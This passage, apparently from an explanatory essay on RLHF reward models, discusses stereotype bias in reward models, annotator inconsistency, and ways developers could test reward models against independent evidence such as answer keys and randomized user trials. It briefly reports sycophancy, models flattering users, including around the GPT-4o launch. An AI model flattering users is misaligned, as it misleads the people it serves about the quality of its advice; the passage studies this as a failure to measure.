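A reward model that avoids stereotypes is not necessarily good either. Another model, InternLM2-7B, ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one 56% of the time, though rewording the instructions changed that preference sharply. The correlations for race and religion also disappear among models built on the same base family, so they may have more to do with the developers' choice of base model than with the benchmark. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train language models with these reward models, so it is unknown how much of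 each bias would reach the replies that users see.

### What independent evidence would look like

Good results can justify a reward model if the method used to judge them is unlikely to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Evaluators can check factual answers against an answer key and code by running it. InstructGPT's better score on questions about common misconceptions is evidence of this kind, and sycophancy tests with known answers would have been useful before the GPT-4o launch.

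Advice is harder to check, but developers could give the new model to a randomly chosen group of users and leave another group on the old one. Some weeks later, they could ask people in both groups whether they solved the problem they came with and whether they still think the advice was good. Repeated use is weaker evidence, since people may return to a model because it flatters them.

For tone, the best evidence may be which assistant people keep for their own use after trying both, since this at least avoids the quirks of the annotation interface. Good results on one kind of task also don't show that the reward model works well on others. A reward model that makes code more reliable may still score political neutrality based on the choices of people who had no view and picked the blander reply.

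Ghafouri and colleagues answer the pragmatic defence by arguing that systematic errors may not average out at scale. But they do not show that cleaner responses lead to better models, and they write that whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency improves a reward model "remains an open empirical question".

A developer could test whether removing inconsistent annotators helps by training one reward model on everyone's labels, a second without the inconsistent annotators, and a third without the same number of annotators chosen at random. Held-back labels could not settle which model is best, because labels from everyone would tend to favour the first model and labels from the consistent annotators would tend to favour the second. The developer would need to train a language model with each reward model and compare the language models' behaviour by some other standard. For harmful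 requests, specialists could judge whether the replies would help someone do real damage.
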